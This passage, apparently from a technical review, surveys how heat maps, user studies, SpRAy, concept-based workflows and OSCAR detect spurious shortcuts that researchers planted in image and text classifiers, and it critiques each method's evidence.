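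A second experiment in the same paper, on text, did include a better model for comparison. Two classifiers sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". One had learned to use names and header text that happened to predict the label. It scored 94.0% on held-out posts but 57.3% on religious websites. The other, trained after the researchers had removed many of these words, scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the websites. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 100 people recruited through a crowdsourcing service to compare explanations from the two classifiers and choose the classifier that would work better in the real world. They repeated this with other people for each way of making and selecting explanations. In every version, people were good at choosing the better classifier, even though the worse one had scored higher on held-out posts.

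These people had no expertise in machine learning and no list of suspect words. But anyone can see that a stranger's name has little to do with atheism, and comparing two models is easier than judging one alone. A developer looking at a heat map of an X-ray often has neither advantage.

### A model that people doubted but did not reject

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues tested separately whether heat maps mark a planted shortcut and whether people act on what they see.

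To test the maps, they pasted birds onto pictures of sky and dogs onto pictures of a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. When they removed the animals, the network still classified 97% of the empty backgrounds as the animal that usually appeared there, so it had learned the shortcut. They then used the structural similarity index, which equals 1 for identical images, to compare maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that marked only the background. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a second reference map, but that reference was partly made from each method's own map of the empty background, which makes a high score easier to get.

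To test people, the researchers trained a different model to recognise ten dog breeds, giving each breed its own background. Beagles appeared in front of a canyon, for example, and pugs on a highway. The 54 participants, most of whom had some experience with machine learning, acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They looked at pictures, predictions and heat maps, then rated how likely they were to recommend selling the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

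| Median rating | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Model that relied on backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |

With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, people doubted the faulty model, although some still recommended it. Most participants also noticed that the maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Integrated gradients did not help. People who saw those maps rated the faulty model 3.05 on average and the sound model 2.81.

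Participants rejected other kinds of faulty model more firmly. A model trained on wrong labels received median ratings of 1, 2 and 1, but people mostly rejected it because its predictions were wrong. People can't use wrong predictions to detect a shortcut when the test images contain the same spurious feature.

### Planting a tag, a stripe and a blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations can reveal a spurious feature that the user doesn't already know about. They used hand X-rays, which show a child's stage of bone development, X-rays of arthritic knees, and photographs of dogs. In each dataset, they added one of three signals to the training images of a single class: a small hospital tag, vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag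 appeared on images labelled "pre-puberty".

They first checked that each model had really learned the shortcut, using what they call a *spurious score*. It is measured on images that lack the signal and that the model does not already assign to the signal's class, *j*:

spurious score = share of these images that the model assigns to *j* once the signal is added

Suppose the model assigns 500 untagged X-rays to age groups other than "pre-puberty". If adding the tag changes 450 of those answers to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as faulty if its score was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and as sound if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and every class.

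These thresholds exclude models that rely only partly on a signal. The COVID-19 model described earlier might have been one of them, since swapping a marker raised the probability for one negative image to only about 50%. The experiment therefore covers very strong shortcuts, which should be the easiest to detect.

The researchers then compared heat maps in three ways, again using structural similarity:

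- The *known-signal measure* compares the faulty model's maps of images that contain the signal with an ideal map that marks only the signal. A high value is good.
- The *cause-for-concern measure* compares the faulty model's maps of ordinary images with a sound model's maps of the same images. A high value is bad, because a developer who sees only ordinary images would notice nothing unusual.
- The *false-alarm measure* compares the two models' maps of images that contain the signal. A high value is bad, because the sound model's maps then look like those of a model that relies on the signal.

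On their scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. These are the values for the hand X-rays:

| Signal | Method | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Tag | SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Tag | Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Tag | Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
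| Blur | Gradient | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Blur | SmoothGrad | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Blur | Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Blur | Guided Backprop | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

All four methods marked the tag fairly well, and Adebayo and colleagues report similar findings for the stripes. None of the methods marked the blur, even on images that contained it.

The maps also marked the tag when the model did not rely on it. The sound model's maps had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 with the ideal map of the tag, compared with 0.65 to 0.81 for the faulty model. For dog photographs explained with plain gradients, the sound model's maps matched the tag better, at 0.76 compared with 0.71 for the faulty model. These are false alarms, because the spurious score shows that adding a tag rarely changed the sound model's answer.

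The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that maps of ordinary images gave no warning of the tag, but three of the methods have values between 0.35 and 0.39, so the faulty and sound models' maps looked quite different by the researchers' own scale. However, a developer normally has no sound model to compare with, and the maps of two sound models might differ just as much if training started from different random weights. A developer also couldn't tell from a difference between maps that they should look for a hospital tag.

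The study also tested two other kinds of explanation. *Concept activation* measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, but the scores for ordinary concepts, such as the wrist, did not indicate a problem. *Training-point ranking* lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. It listed tagged training images when the researchers started from a tagged image, but a developer would have to know to choose one.

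### When 200 people judged the models

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate models that classified dog breeds. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals, but not the other. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, concept scores, influential training images or predictions alone, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for use.

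| Median rating | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People who knew nothing about the signals did not clearly reject the faulty model, whichever of the three kinds of explanation they saw. Their median rating was 3, the middle of the scale, for each kind. Telling people about the signals helped only those who saw concept scores.

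People who saw only predictions gave the faulty model a median rating of 4, whether or not they knew about the signals. SmoothGrad heat maps lowered this to 3 without lowering the rating of the sound model. A team that investigates every model with a middling rating might therefore catch the fault, but one that rejects a model only when its reviewers clearly object would miss it.

A rating also doesn't show whether a person found the shortcut. Someone might notice that the map highlights a tag but consider it harmless, or distrust the model because the map looks untidy. In the husky experiment, students were asked how they thought the classifier worked, which is closer to what a developer needs to know.

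Several differences could explain why the husky students did so much better. They had more training in machine learning than most of the 200 participants, they saw two revealing errors, and snow fills much more of a picture than a tag does. The experiments can't show which difference mattered most.

### Evidence in heat maps that people miss

People may miss a shortcut because the heat map contains no evidence of it or because they can't recognise the evidence. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these explanations by replacing the person with a trained classifier. The classifier takes one heat map at a time and predicts whether it came from a faulty model or a sound one. If its accuracy is no better than 50%, the maps probably contain no usable evidence.

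The researchers used two collections of simple computer-drawn shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. As the spurious signal, they added a small square in a corner, a vertical stripe, or random noise over the whole image. For each signal, they trained 100 faulty models and 100 sound ones and used integrated gradients to produce attribution maps for them. They trained the classifier on maps from 70 models of each kind and tested it on maps from the other 30, so it could not succeed by memorising particular models.

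| Planted signal | Accuracy, dSprites | Accuracy, 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 99.6% |
| Noise | 71.7% | 98.7% |

The classifier often succeeded even when the image did not contain the signal. On dSprites images without the signal, accuracy was 84% to 90% for the signal's class and 59% to 69% for other classes. On 3dshapes, accuracy was above 98% in both cases, although Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in the maps from the other classes that would alert a person.

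So the 2022 user study does not show that heat maps lack evidence of unknown shortcuts. But the classifier had an advantage that no developer has. It was trained on 140 models already known to be faulty or not, and the faulty ones all had the same fault as the faulty models in the test. Each signal had its own classifier, so the results don't show whether a classifier trained on stripes would also recognise noise. A developer could train hundreds of models with a planted hospital tag and build a tag detector from their heat maps, but they would have to think of hospital tags first.

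Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the three similarity measures. They made some artificial heat maps that marked exactly the right area and others that were pure noise. On the known-signal measure, the perfect maps scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965. On the other two measures, both kinds of map scored at least 0.99. Adebayo and colleagues had found that two images of random noise have almost no similarity, so the index evidently depends heavily on what the maps look like. The judgements of the 200 people do not depend on the index, which is a good reason to give them more weight than the similarity values.

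### Simulated users

User studies are expensive, so some researchers simulate the participants. In one test, Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial features that predicted the label in the training and tuning data but not in the test data. They trained pairs of models whose tuning accuracy differed by at most 0.1 percentage points but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5. A simulated user received several explanations from each model, marked every artificial feature in them as untrustworthy, and chose the model with fewer predictions that depended on marked features. It chose the better model more often with LIME than with the other explanation methods, especially when SP-LIME selected the predictions to explain.

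The simulated user recognised every artificial feature on sight, so the test measures whether explanations display a spurious feature, but not whether a person would recognise it as spurious.

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) compared a simulated user with real ones. The researchers planted a fault in a table of adults' incomes by changing the ages of 10% of the high earners to the average, 38. Being exactly 38 then spuriously predicted a high income. The simulated user was a machine-learning model trained on examples to decide whether a dataset contained the fault. Human participants practised on 15 examples with feedback and then judged 15 more.

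| Information shown, for 1,000 people in the table | Simulated user | Human participants |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | 100% | 67.4% |
| Curves from a generalised additive model | 100% | 64.4% |
| LIME scores | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| Predictions only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The simulation ranked the four options in the same order as the human results, apart from a tie at the top, so it is useful for choosing which explanations to test on people. But it greatly overestimated how well people would do, and Chen and colleagues warn against treating its accuracy as a forecast of human performance.

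With SHAP values for just one person in the table, the simulated user was right 63.2% of the time, because a single row gives little evidence of an unusual cluster of 38-year-olds. Accuracy rose to 84% with ten people and 99.8% with 100.

The human participants knew that a fault might be present and had practised finding it. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier study that was closer to ordinary development work, in which 11 data scientists were asked to explore a model with explanation tools and suggest what might be wrong. Four mentioned this age fault, and three mentioned another planted fault, in which several columns held the same information.

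### Shortcuts missing from the inspected image

A heat map may give little sign of a shortcut when the spurious feature is missing from the image, as with the cat pictures that had no watermark. The additive model from earlier computes its score as lesion + 3 × marker. For an image with a lesion but no marker, and a baseline with neither, integrated gradients gives the lesion 1 and the marker 0. A sound model that used only the lesion would get the same attributions.

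Attribution can register the missing marker if the baseline contains one, in which case the marker's absence from the image receives −3. The plain gradient in this simple model would also still be 3. But a real network may have a marker detector that activates only when most of a marker is present, in which case the gradient without a marker is also zero. Even when the map highlights the empty corner, the developer sees only a patch of black background and has to guess what might have been there.

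Rare features make this worse. If a marker appears on 5% of images, there is a 60% chance that ten random images all lack it, and a developer would need to look at 59 to have a 95% chance of seeing one that has it. A program that searches the heat maps of a whole dataset isn't limited by how many images a person can inspect.

In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (October 2025), Bacha and George approach the problem from the training data. They trained a network to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the bottom-right corner of the sheep pictures. The test pictures had no square, and the network often mistook sheep for cows. In one misclassified picture, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep. The map looked sensible but did not reveal the cause of the error, because the missing square could not appear on it.

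Their method asks which parts of which training images influenced the prediction. It starts from the *loss*, the number that training tries to reduce, which is high when the network's answer is wrong. For any image, the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights shows how training on that image would change the network. Two images with similar gradients push the weights in similar directions, so Bacha and George measure influence by the angle between the gradients:

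influence = cos(gradient for the training image, gradient for the test image)

A positive value means that more training on the first image should reduce the loss on the second. The method then takes the gradient of this influence with respect to each pixel of the training image, which gives a heat map of that image instead of the test image. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were of sheep with red squares, and the maps highlighted the squares more than the animals. When Bacha and George put the square on a larger share of the training images, the network relied on it more and the maps highlighted it more strongly.

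In a more general test of the maps, a network took one additional training step on a partly masked image. Keeping the 20% of pixels with the highest scores lowered the loss on the related test image by 0.078 on average, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. The highlighted pixels therefore affected what the network learned, at least in small pictures of everyday objects.

The red-square experiment is promising because it starts from an ordinary error, which a developer can find without suspecting a spurious feature. But the square was on the training pictures of sheep, so almost any influential picture of a sheep would have shown it. Running Grad-CAM on the training pictures might have revealed it too. The square was also easy to see, and Bacha and George knew it was there. A blurred background would be harder to recognise on a map of either kind. The method also needs an informative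 error to start from, and there might not be one if every tuning image of a sheep had a red square.

### User studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent work so far gives little reason to revise the 2022 result. Many newer methods explain a model through concepts, such as "snow" or "wheel", which should help when a heat map marks a place without showing what the model uses there. However, several of the user studies don't test whether people find an unsuspected fault. The 58 participants in *ConEx* (2026) matched highlighted concepts with examples and described them in a word or two, which tests whether the concepts are understandable. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether heat maps gave enough information and whether they trusted the model's classification, but high trust is a good result only if the model is trustworthy.

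In other studies, participants learned about the kind of fault in advance, like the group that Adebayo and colleagues told about the signals. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants read an explanation of shortcut learning, with wolves and snow as the example, and then marked concepts that a model should not use. The researchers had also added some potentially spurious concepts to the list. *When more precision is worse* (2026) examined whether people notice when the example images in an explanation are a poor match for a railway scene, but an instruction video had already taught them how a match can fail.

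*Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a dissertation, describes three experiments, with 1,150 participants in total, that measured whether explanations helped people predict a classifier's decisions. One revisited huskies and wolves, using equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge of the animals. The dissertation reports that people made worse predictions with uninformative explanations than with none. A team that uses a poor attribution method may therefore be worse off than one that uses none.

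An experiment on discrimination is closer to the situation of an unsuspecting developer. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) varied how much persuasive but unhelpful material an explanation contained, and tested whether people noticed that the model discriminated by race or gender. This material led people to support models that they should have rejected.

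Some papers claim, without testing it on people, that a method would expose an unknown fault. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) planted coughs in the training recordings of a model that recognises emotions in speech. The model's attributions located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92, and the paper concludes that they would have exposed the problem to a developer who did not know about it. But this test used recordings that contained a cough, and in the paper's example, a model trained on clean recordings also gave some weight to the cough. A developer with only one model might therefore be unable to tell whether it was faulty.

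*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes judging explanations by the decisions they lead to. For debugging, this means measuring the model's accuracy on test data after the developer has tried to fix it. For auditing, it means checking whether the auditor names the right bias. Either measure would be more informative than asking people whether they would recommend a model, provided the test data don't contain the same shortcut.

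Developers may also be able to rely less on people noticing spurious features. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) identifies combinations of concepts behind a model's behaviour and sorts them by plausibility. Many were only partly plausible, such as explanations for ships that included water. Someone still has to decide which concepts are relevant, but they can review a list of words instead of thousands of images.

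*UNMASK* (2026), which looks for shortcuts in text classifiers, screens candidate features with a statistical test. Suppose exclamation marks are common in positive film reviews. The test compares how often the model calls negative reviews positive when they contain an exclamation mark and when they don't. A significantly higher rate with the exclamation mark suggests that the model relies on it. This can expose a feature that nobody would have suspected, but only if the feature is among the candidates and the data include enough negative reviews that contain it.

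## How can thousands of heat maps be searched for a recurring shortcut?

Looking through heat maps one by one is a slow way to find a rare shortcut. In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) created a shortcut in a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They removed every negative sentence that contained the word "movie", so that the word always predicted a positive label, and trained BERT, a language model, to classify the remaining sentences. On test reviews containing "movie", its accuracy was 47.5%, no better than guessing.

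Fewer than 3.3% of the reviews contained the word, so these errors could lower the model's overall accuracy by at most 1.7 percentage points, which a developer would hardly notice.

### The chance of picking a revealing example

If a shortcut affects 3.3% of inputs, the chance of meeting it at least once in *n* randomly chosen heat maps is

1 − 0.967ⁿ

The chance of seeing at least one example of the shortcut is about 29% with ten maps, 50% with 21 and 95% with 90. Because one example may look like an accident, a developer may want to see at least three, and a 95% chance of that requires looking at about 190 maps.

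People can also look at an example without noticing the shortcut. Idahl and colleagues, who already knew about the fault, considered it easy to spot in reviews where integrated gradients highlighted "movie", but that word is unsurprising in a film review. The user studies discussed earlier showed that people often fail to reject a faulty model even when its heat maps mark the spurious feature.

Idahl and colleagues describe a planted cue by two numbers:

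- *Coverage* is the share of all inputs that contain the cue.
- *Productivity* is the share of those inputs that have the cue's most common label.

The hospital marker in the earlier example, which appeared on 90% of positives and 10% of negatives, has a coverage of 50% and a productivity of 90%. In the altered film reviews, "movie" has a coverage below 3.3% but a productivity of 100%. A shortcut with low coverage is hard to find by sampling, but learning it can still help the model predict the training labels if its productivity is high.

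Many user studies avoid the sampling problem by showing participants only inputs that contain the planted cue. Idahl and colleagues point out that a developer cannot do this without already knowing the cue. They suggest having software summarise the explanations for a whole dataset, but did not test this on the film reviews.

### Grouping similar heat maps

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, by Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues, introduced a way to do this for images called *spectral relevance analysis*, or SpRAy. It works on one class at a time:

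1. Compute a heat map for every image in the class. The researchers used LRP.
2. Shrink all the maps to the same small size, such as 20 × 20, by adding up the scores in each cell.
3. Link each map to the few maps most similar to it.
4. Use the links to divide the maps into groups.
5. Look at some images and heat maps from each group.

Shrinking the maps speeds up the comparison and makes it less sensitive to small differences. Grids of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 50 × 50 gave similar results. The number of links per map is the natural logarithm of the number of maps, or about 7 for 1,000 maps.

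The word "spectral" refers to step 4, which uses the eigenvalues of a matrix to estimate how many groups there are:

L = D − W

Here *W* has a 1 wherever two maps are linked and a 0 elsewhere, and *D* has each map's number of links on its diagonal. The number of zero eigenvalues of *L* equals the number of groups with no links between them. Suppose there are four maps, with A linked to B and C linked to D. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. If B is also linked to C, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.59, 2 and 3.41, and the second is still well below the third.

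Groups of real heat maps nearly always have some links between them, so the software looks for a few eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump, called an *eigengap*. A class with a large eigengap after several small values probably contains several distinct kinds of heat map. The researchers used a normalised version of *L* so that they could compare classes of different sizes and decide which to inspect first.

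### The copyright tag on the horse pictures

Lapuschkin and colleagues tested SpRAy on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of 9,963 photographs covering 20 object classes. They compared a neural network with a Fisher vector model, an older kind of classifier that summarises small local patterns in an image. The two had almost the same average precision on horses, at 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector model.

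The network's heat maps marked the horse and rider, but for some pictures the older model's maps mainly marked a copyright tag in the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which nobody had noticed when the collection became a standard benchmark. The older model no longer recognised the horse in a picture after the researchers edited out the tag, and it classified a sports car as a horse after they added the tag to the car's picture.

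SpRAy divided the older model's heat maps for horses into four groups. One marked horses and riders, and another marked hurdles and other equipment from riding competitions. The remaining two marked the tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. SpRAy presumably separated these because the tag fell in a different part of the shrunken map. A person still had to recognise that the two groups showed the same shortcut.

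Neither grouping the photographs themselves nor grouping the network's heat maps separated the tagged photographs from the rest. The tag groups therefore reflected something about the older model, not just a visible difference between the photographs.

However, the researchers already knew about the tag from looking at individual heat maps, so the result shows that SpRAy can recover a known shortcut. The tag was also fairly easy to find by hand, since a random sample of ten horse pictures has an 89% chance of including at least one with a tag.

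SpRAy also led to the discovery of a new shortcut, this time in the neural network. The eigenvalues for the "aeroplane" class had large gaps, and one group of heat maps highlighted the edges of the images. The network accepted only square images, so the software had padded other images by repeating their border pixels. For aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they previously looked through heat maps for all 20 classes, so it is better evidence for SpRAy than the tag.

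### Comparing each map with an outline

If someone has marked the relevant part of each image, software can measure how well each heat map matches the marked area and list the worst matches first. *Shared Interest* ranks images this way for any type of model. The method can draw attention to a rare fault because a map can score low without resembling any others.

Singh, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Agreement Between Saliency Maps and Human-Labeled Regions of Interest*, applied the idea to a model that distinguishes 26 skin conditions and a category for everything else. Each case consisted of one to six photographs and 45 facts about the patient, such as age. The model's first choice was correct in 66% of cases. The researchers took 1,309 random cases from the model's test data and asked three people to outline the relevant skin in the photographs. They made the heat maps with integrated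 gradients and used two measures of agreement:

- The *Dice score* is twice the area shared by the highlighted region and the outline, divided by the sum of their areas. For the earlier example of a lesion that fills 2% of an image, inside a highlighted 8%, the score is 2 × 2 / (2 + 8), or 0.4.
- *Spearman rank correlation* checks whether pixels with higher attributions also tend to be the ones that people marked. It does not require a cut-off for what counts as highlighted.

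By comparing these scores across conditions and patient groups, the researchers found maps that highlighted normal anatomy, such as hair, nails and lips. Singh and colleagues call such findings candidate spurious associations and suggest using them to decide what new data to collect.

A recurring feature is only a candidate shortcut, because some skin conditions mainly affect particular parts of the body. A model that uses a fingernail to work out where a rash is may be using valid information, and it takes a dermatologist to judge this. The study also gave each case the highest score of any of its photographs, which could hide a fault, because a case with one good map and five bad ones would get the good map's score.

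Outlines are expensive too. Three people marking 1,309 cases have to draw at least 3,927 outlines, even if every case has only one photograph. Some collections already include rough outlines, as PASCAL VOC does with a box around each object. Lapuschkin and colleagues used these boxes to calculate a ratio for each class:

average positive score per pixel outside the box / average positive score per pixel inside it

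The older model had high ratios for boats and aeroplanes because it relied on water and sky. The network had high ratios for chairs, dining tables and sofas, which often appear together in photographs. A high ratio therefore identifies a class for which the model relies on the surroundings, but the developer still has to find out which part of the surroundings matters and whether it is spurious.

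No overlap score can detect a spurious feature inside the outline. For example, a model that identifies the scanner from the contrast of the lung tissue could produce heat maps that match the lungs perfectly.

### Looking for shortcuts inside the network

SpRAy works best when a shortcut is always in the same place. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, describe a workflow that also compares what happens inside the network. They tested it on four public medical datasets, using spurious features that were already there and others that they added:

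| Data | Task | Existing feature | Planted feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019, skin photographs | Melanoma | Plasters, rulers, skin markings | Black circle, as if seen through a microscope |
| HyperKvasir, endoscopy images | Abnormalities of the digestive tract | Insertion tubes | Timestamp |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays | Enlarged heart | Pacemakers | Increased brightness |
| PTB-XL, heart recordings | Heart disease | None studied | Noise in one channel |

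LRP passes relevance back through every layer, so the software can stop partway and record how much relevance each internal channel received. A channel responds to a learned pattern, such as a set of evenly spaced lines. The software keeps only the highest relevance value for each channel, so each image gets a list of numbers that describes which patterns the model used but not where they were.

Suppose one photograph has a ruler on the left and another has it on the right. Their heat maps share no highlighted pixels, so comparing them pixel by pixel gives a similarity of zero. But if a "ruler" channel receives 80% of the relevance in both photographs and a "lesion" channel receives 20%, comparing them by each channel's share of relevance gives an exact match.

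Pahde and colleagues found this difference in a network trained to detect melanoma. Grouping ordinary heat maps revealed the black circle, which was always in the same place, but left images with rulers scattered among the others. Grouping the internal descriptions revealed both features.

Instead of comparing images to find those the model handles similarly, the workflow can compare channels by their relevance values across the images to find those that matter for the same images. The software plots similar channels close together, and a person checks any small group far from the rest by looking at the images for which its channels matter most. In the melanoma network, this revealed one group of channels for rulers and another for a bluish tint. Another method, which compares channels by how strongly they respond to each other's typical images, found rulers and white hair.

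No single view was enough to find all the planted features. The increased brightness of the X-rays was hard to see in the plot of channels but easy to find by grouping images. The timestamp and the noise were sometimes hard to recognise as unusual concepts because the model used them so much. For such cases, the researchers recommend PCX, a method that divides a model's predictions into several typical strategies and shows an example of each, including the most common ones.

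Pahde and colleagues report that they detected every spurious feature they considered. This is encouraging because the features were varied, and especially because they included brightness, which has no location. But the researchers had planted some of the features and knew most of the others from earlier work, so they could choose the view that showed each one best and recognise it when it appeared. The experiments don't show how often a team without this knowledge would succeed.

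### From a few examples to a full list

Once a person has recognised a shortcut in a few images, the workflow can search for more. It trains a simple classifier on the network's internal values to separate images with the feature from images without it. The classifier gives a direction *h* in the space of those values, and the software scores each remaining image by how far it lies in that direction:

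score = h · a(x)

Here *a*(*x*) is the list of internal values for image *x*. A person checks the highest-scoring images and corrects the labels, and the software repeats the calculation with the larger set of examples.

Pahde and colleagues looked at the highest-scoring images labelled as having no ruler or pacemaker and found rulers and pacemakers that the labelling had missed. A direction usually worked better than a single channel. The choice of layer also mattered, since pacemakers were easy to detect in a network's later layers but not in its early ones.

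This search can supply the group labels that developers usually lack, so that they can sort the test images by marker.

### Testing a suspected attribute with OSCAR

Some attributes are hard for people to recognise in a heat map even when they know what to look for. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, developed a method called OSCAR for attributes such as a patient's sex, which a network can read from a brain scan but doctors generally cannot. Published in December 2025, it compares heat maps from three models:

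- The *audited model* predicts the disease and may use the attribute as a shortcut.
- The *balanced model* also predicts the disease, but its training data have similar rates of disease in both sexes.
- The *attribute model* predicts the patient's sex.

The software divides each heat map into regions and ranks the regions by their average score. It then takes each region's median rank across all test images, which gives one ranking per model. If the audited model uses sex as a shortcut, its ranking should resemble the attribute model's.

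Some resemblance could be innocent, because the same part of the image may be useful for recognising both sex and disease. OSCAR therefore removes whatever the balanced model's ranking can explain and measures the correlation between what is left. This is a *partial correlation*:

r(A, S given B) = (r_AS − r_AB × r_SB) / √((1 − r_AB²) × (1 − r_SB²))

*A*, *B* and *S* stand for the audited, balanced and attribute models, and each *r* on the right is an ordinary correlation between two rankings. If the audited and attribute models have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.5 with the balanced model, the partial correlation is 0.73. If their correlation with each other is 0.25 instead, the partial correlation is zero, because their resemblance to the balanced model explains all of the 0.25.

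Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on three tasks. For faces and chest X-rays, they trained the audited models on 10,000 images, of which only 50 went against the planted association. In the X-ray data, for example, nearly all the patients with fluid around the lungs were women and nearly all those without it were men.

| Images | Task | Attribute | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA faces | Blond hair | Gender | 0.85 to 0.97 |
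| CheXpert X-rays | Fluid around the lungs | Sex | 0.76 to 0.92 |
| ADNI brain scans | Alzheimer's disease | Sex | 0.89 |

The ranges cover two network designs and several ways of dividing the images into regions. As the researchers added training images that went against the association, the partial correlation fell towards zero for X-rays and became negative for faces. Repeating the training on faces with different random starting points gave similar results. So OSCAR responded to the strength of the association, which a useful test has to do.

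It also distinguished between a network using an attribute and merely encoding it. A simple classifier that read one X-ray network's internal values predicted sex about equally well in the most biased version (AUC 0.924) and the balanced version (AUC 0.909), although the biased network relied on this information much more.

OSCAR also maps the regions that contribute most to the correlation. For faces, these regions were often in the lower part of the face. For X-rays, they were spread over much of the image, which may reflect the shadow of breast tissue.

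### What OSCAR needs from the developer

OSCAR can't discover an attribute that nobody has named. The developer has to choose it, label it in the data, assemble a balanced training set and train two more models. Balancing may be difficult in medicine. In the brain-scan data, the biased training set had only two women with Alzheimer's disease and four men without it, and even the balanced set had unequal groups.

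A developer with these labels could find many shortcuts more simply by comparing accuracy between groups. One of the biased X-ray networks was right only about 26% of the time for its worst group, which would alarm a developer even without heat maps. OSCAR is mainly useful for suggesting where in the image the shortcut lies.

The images also have to be aligned, so that a given region shows roughly the same part of the body in each one. This is a reasonable assumption for brain scans that software has matched to a standard atlas, but less so for photographs of skin lesions taken from different angles.

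The *p*-values reported for OSCAR are probably too small. Its statistical test shuffles the regions 10,000 times to see how often an equally strong correlation would arise by chance. But neighbouring regions of a smooth heat map tend to have similar ranks, and shuffling them separately destroys this pattern. In one of the networks, Grad-CAM produces only a 7 × 7 grid, which the software stretches over a larger number of regions, so those regions are not independent evidence.

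### Several shortcut patterns in one dataset

OSCAR combines all the images into one ranking, which can hide a shortcut that appears in different places in different images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, August 2026) extends OSCAR to find several patterns. The new method uses the same three kinds of model but calculates the correlations separately for each image.

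Each image gets a shortcut map and a task map. The shortcut map shows where the audited model agrees with the attribute model after the software has removed what the balanced model explains. The task map shows where the audited model agrees with the balanced model after the software has removed what the attribute model explains. The score for region *i* is a product:

cᵢ = z₁ᵢ × z₂ᵢ

The two *z* values show how much higher or lower each model ranks the region than expected. The score is 3 if they are 2 and 1.5, but also if they are −2 and −1.5, when both models rank the region unusually low. The audited model may therefore hardly use a region that is bright on a shortcut map, and Achara and colleagues warn against reading the maps as ordinary measures of importance.

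The software joins each image's two maps and searches for recurring patterns. It can use K-means, which puts each image in one group, or non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes each image as a mixture of patterns. The main experiments used mixtures of eight patterns. A person looks at each pattern alongside the ten images where it is strongest.

The researchers tested convolutional networks and vision transformers on five datasets: the faces and X-rays, birds on land or water backgrounds, tissue slides from different medical centres, and skin images from two sources. The model misclassified nine of the ten face images most typical of one pattern, and nine of the ten showed men. On the X-rays, the shortcut patterns were mostly around the breast shadow or below the lungs, while the task patterns highlighted the lungs.

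The patterns on the tissue slides were harder to interpret because differences in stain and scanner affect the whole slide, so dividing it into regions helps little.

### Choosing which images to review

The patterns can also help a team decide which images to review first. The researchers split each test set in half and used one half to estimate the model's error rate for each pattern. They gave every image in the other half a risk score, the average of these error rates weighted by how strongly the image expresses each pattern. For example, if an image is weighted 70% toward a pattern with a 40% error rate and 30% toward one with a 10% error rate, its risk score is 31%.

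For most of the datasets, the half to be ranked contained 500 images, so the riskiest 20% were 100 images. Across the datasets and models, this group contained considerably more than 20% of the errors. Reviewing this group first would save time when new images have no labels yet. If labels are available, the developer can find the errors directly, and the patterns are useful mainly for suggesting what the errors have in common.

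The test sets contained equal numbers of images from all four combinations of label and attribute. Ordinary data would contain fewer images that go against the association, and so fewer errors of this kind to find.

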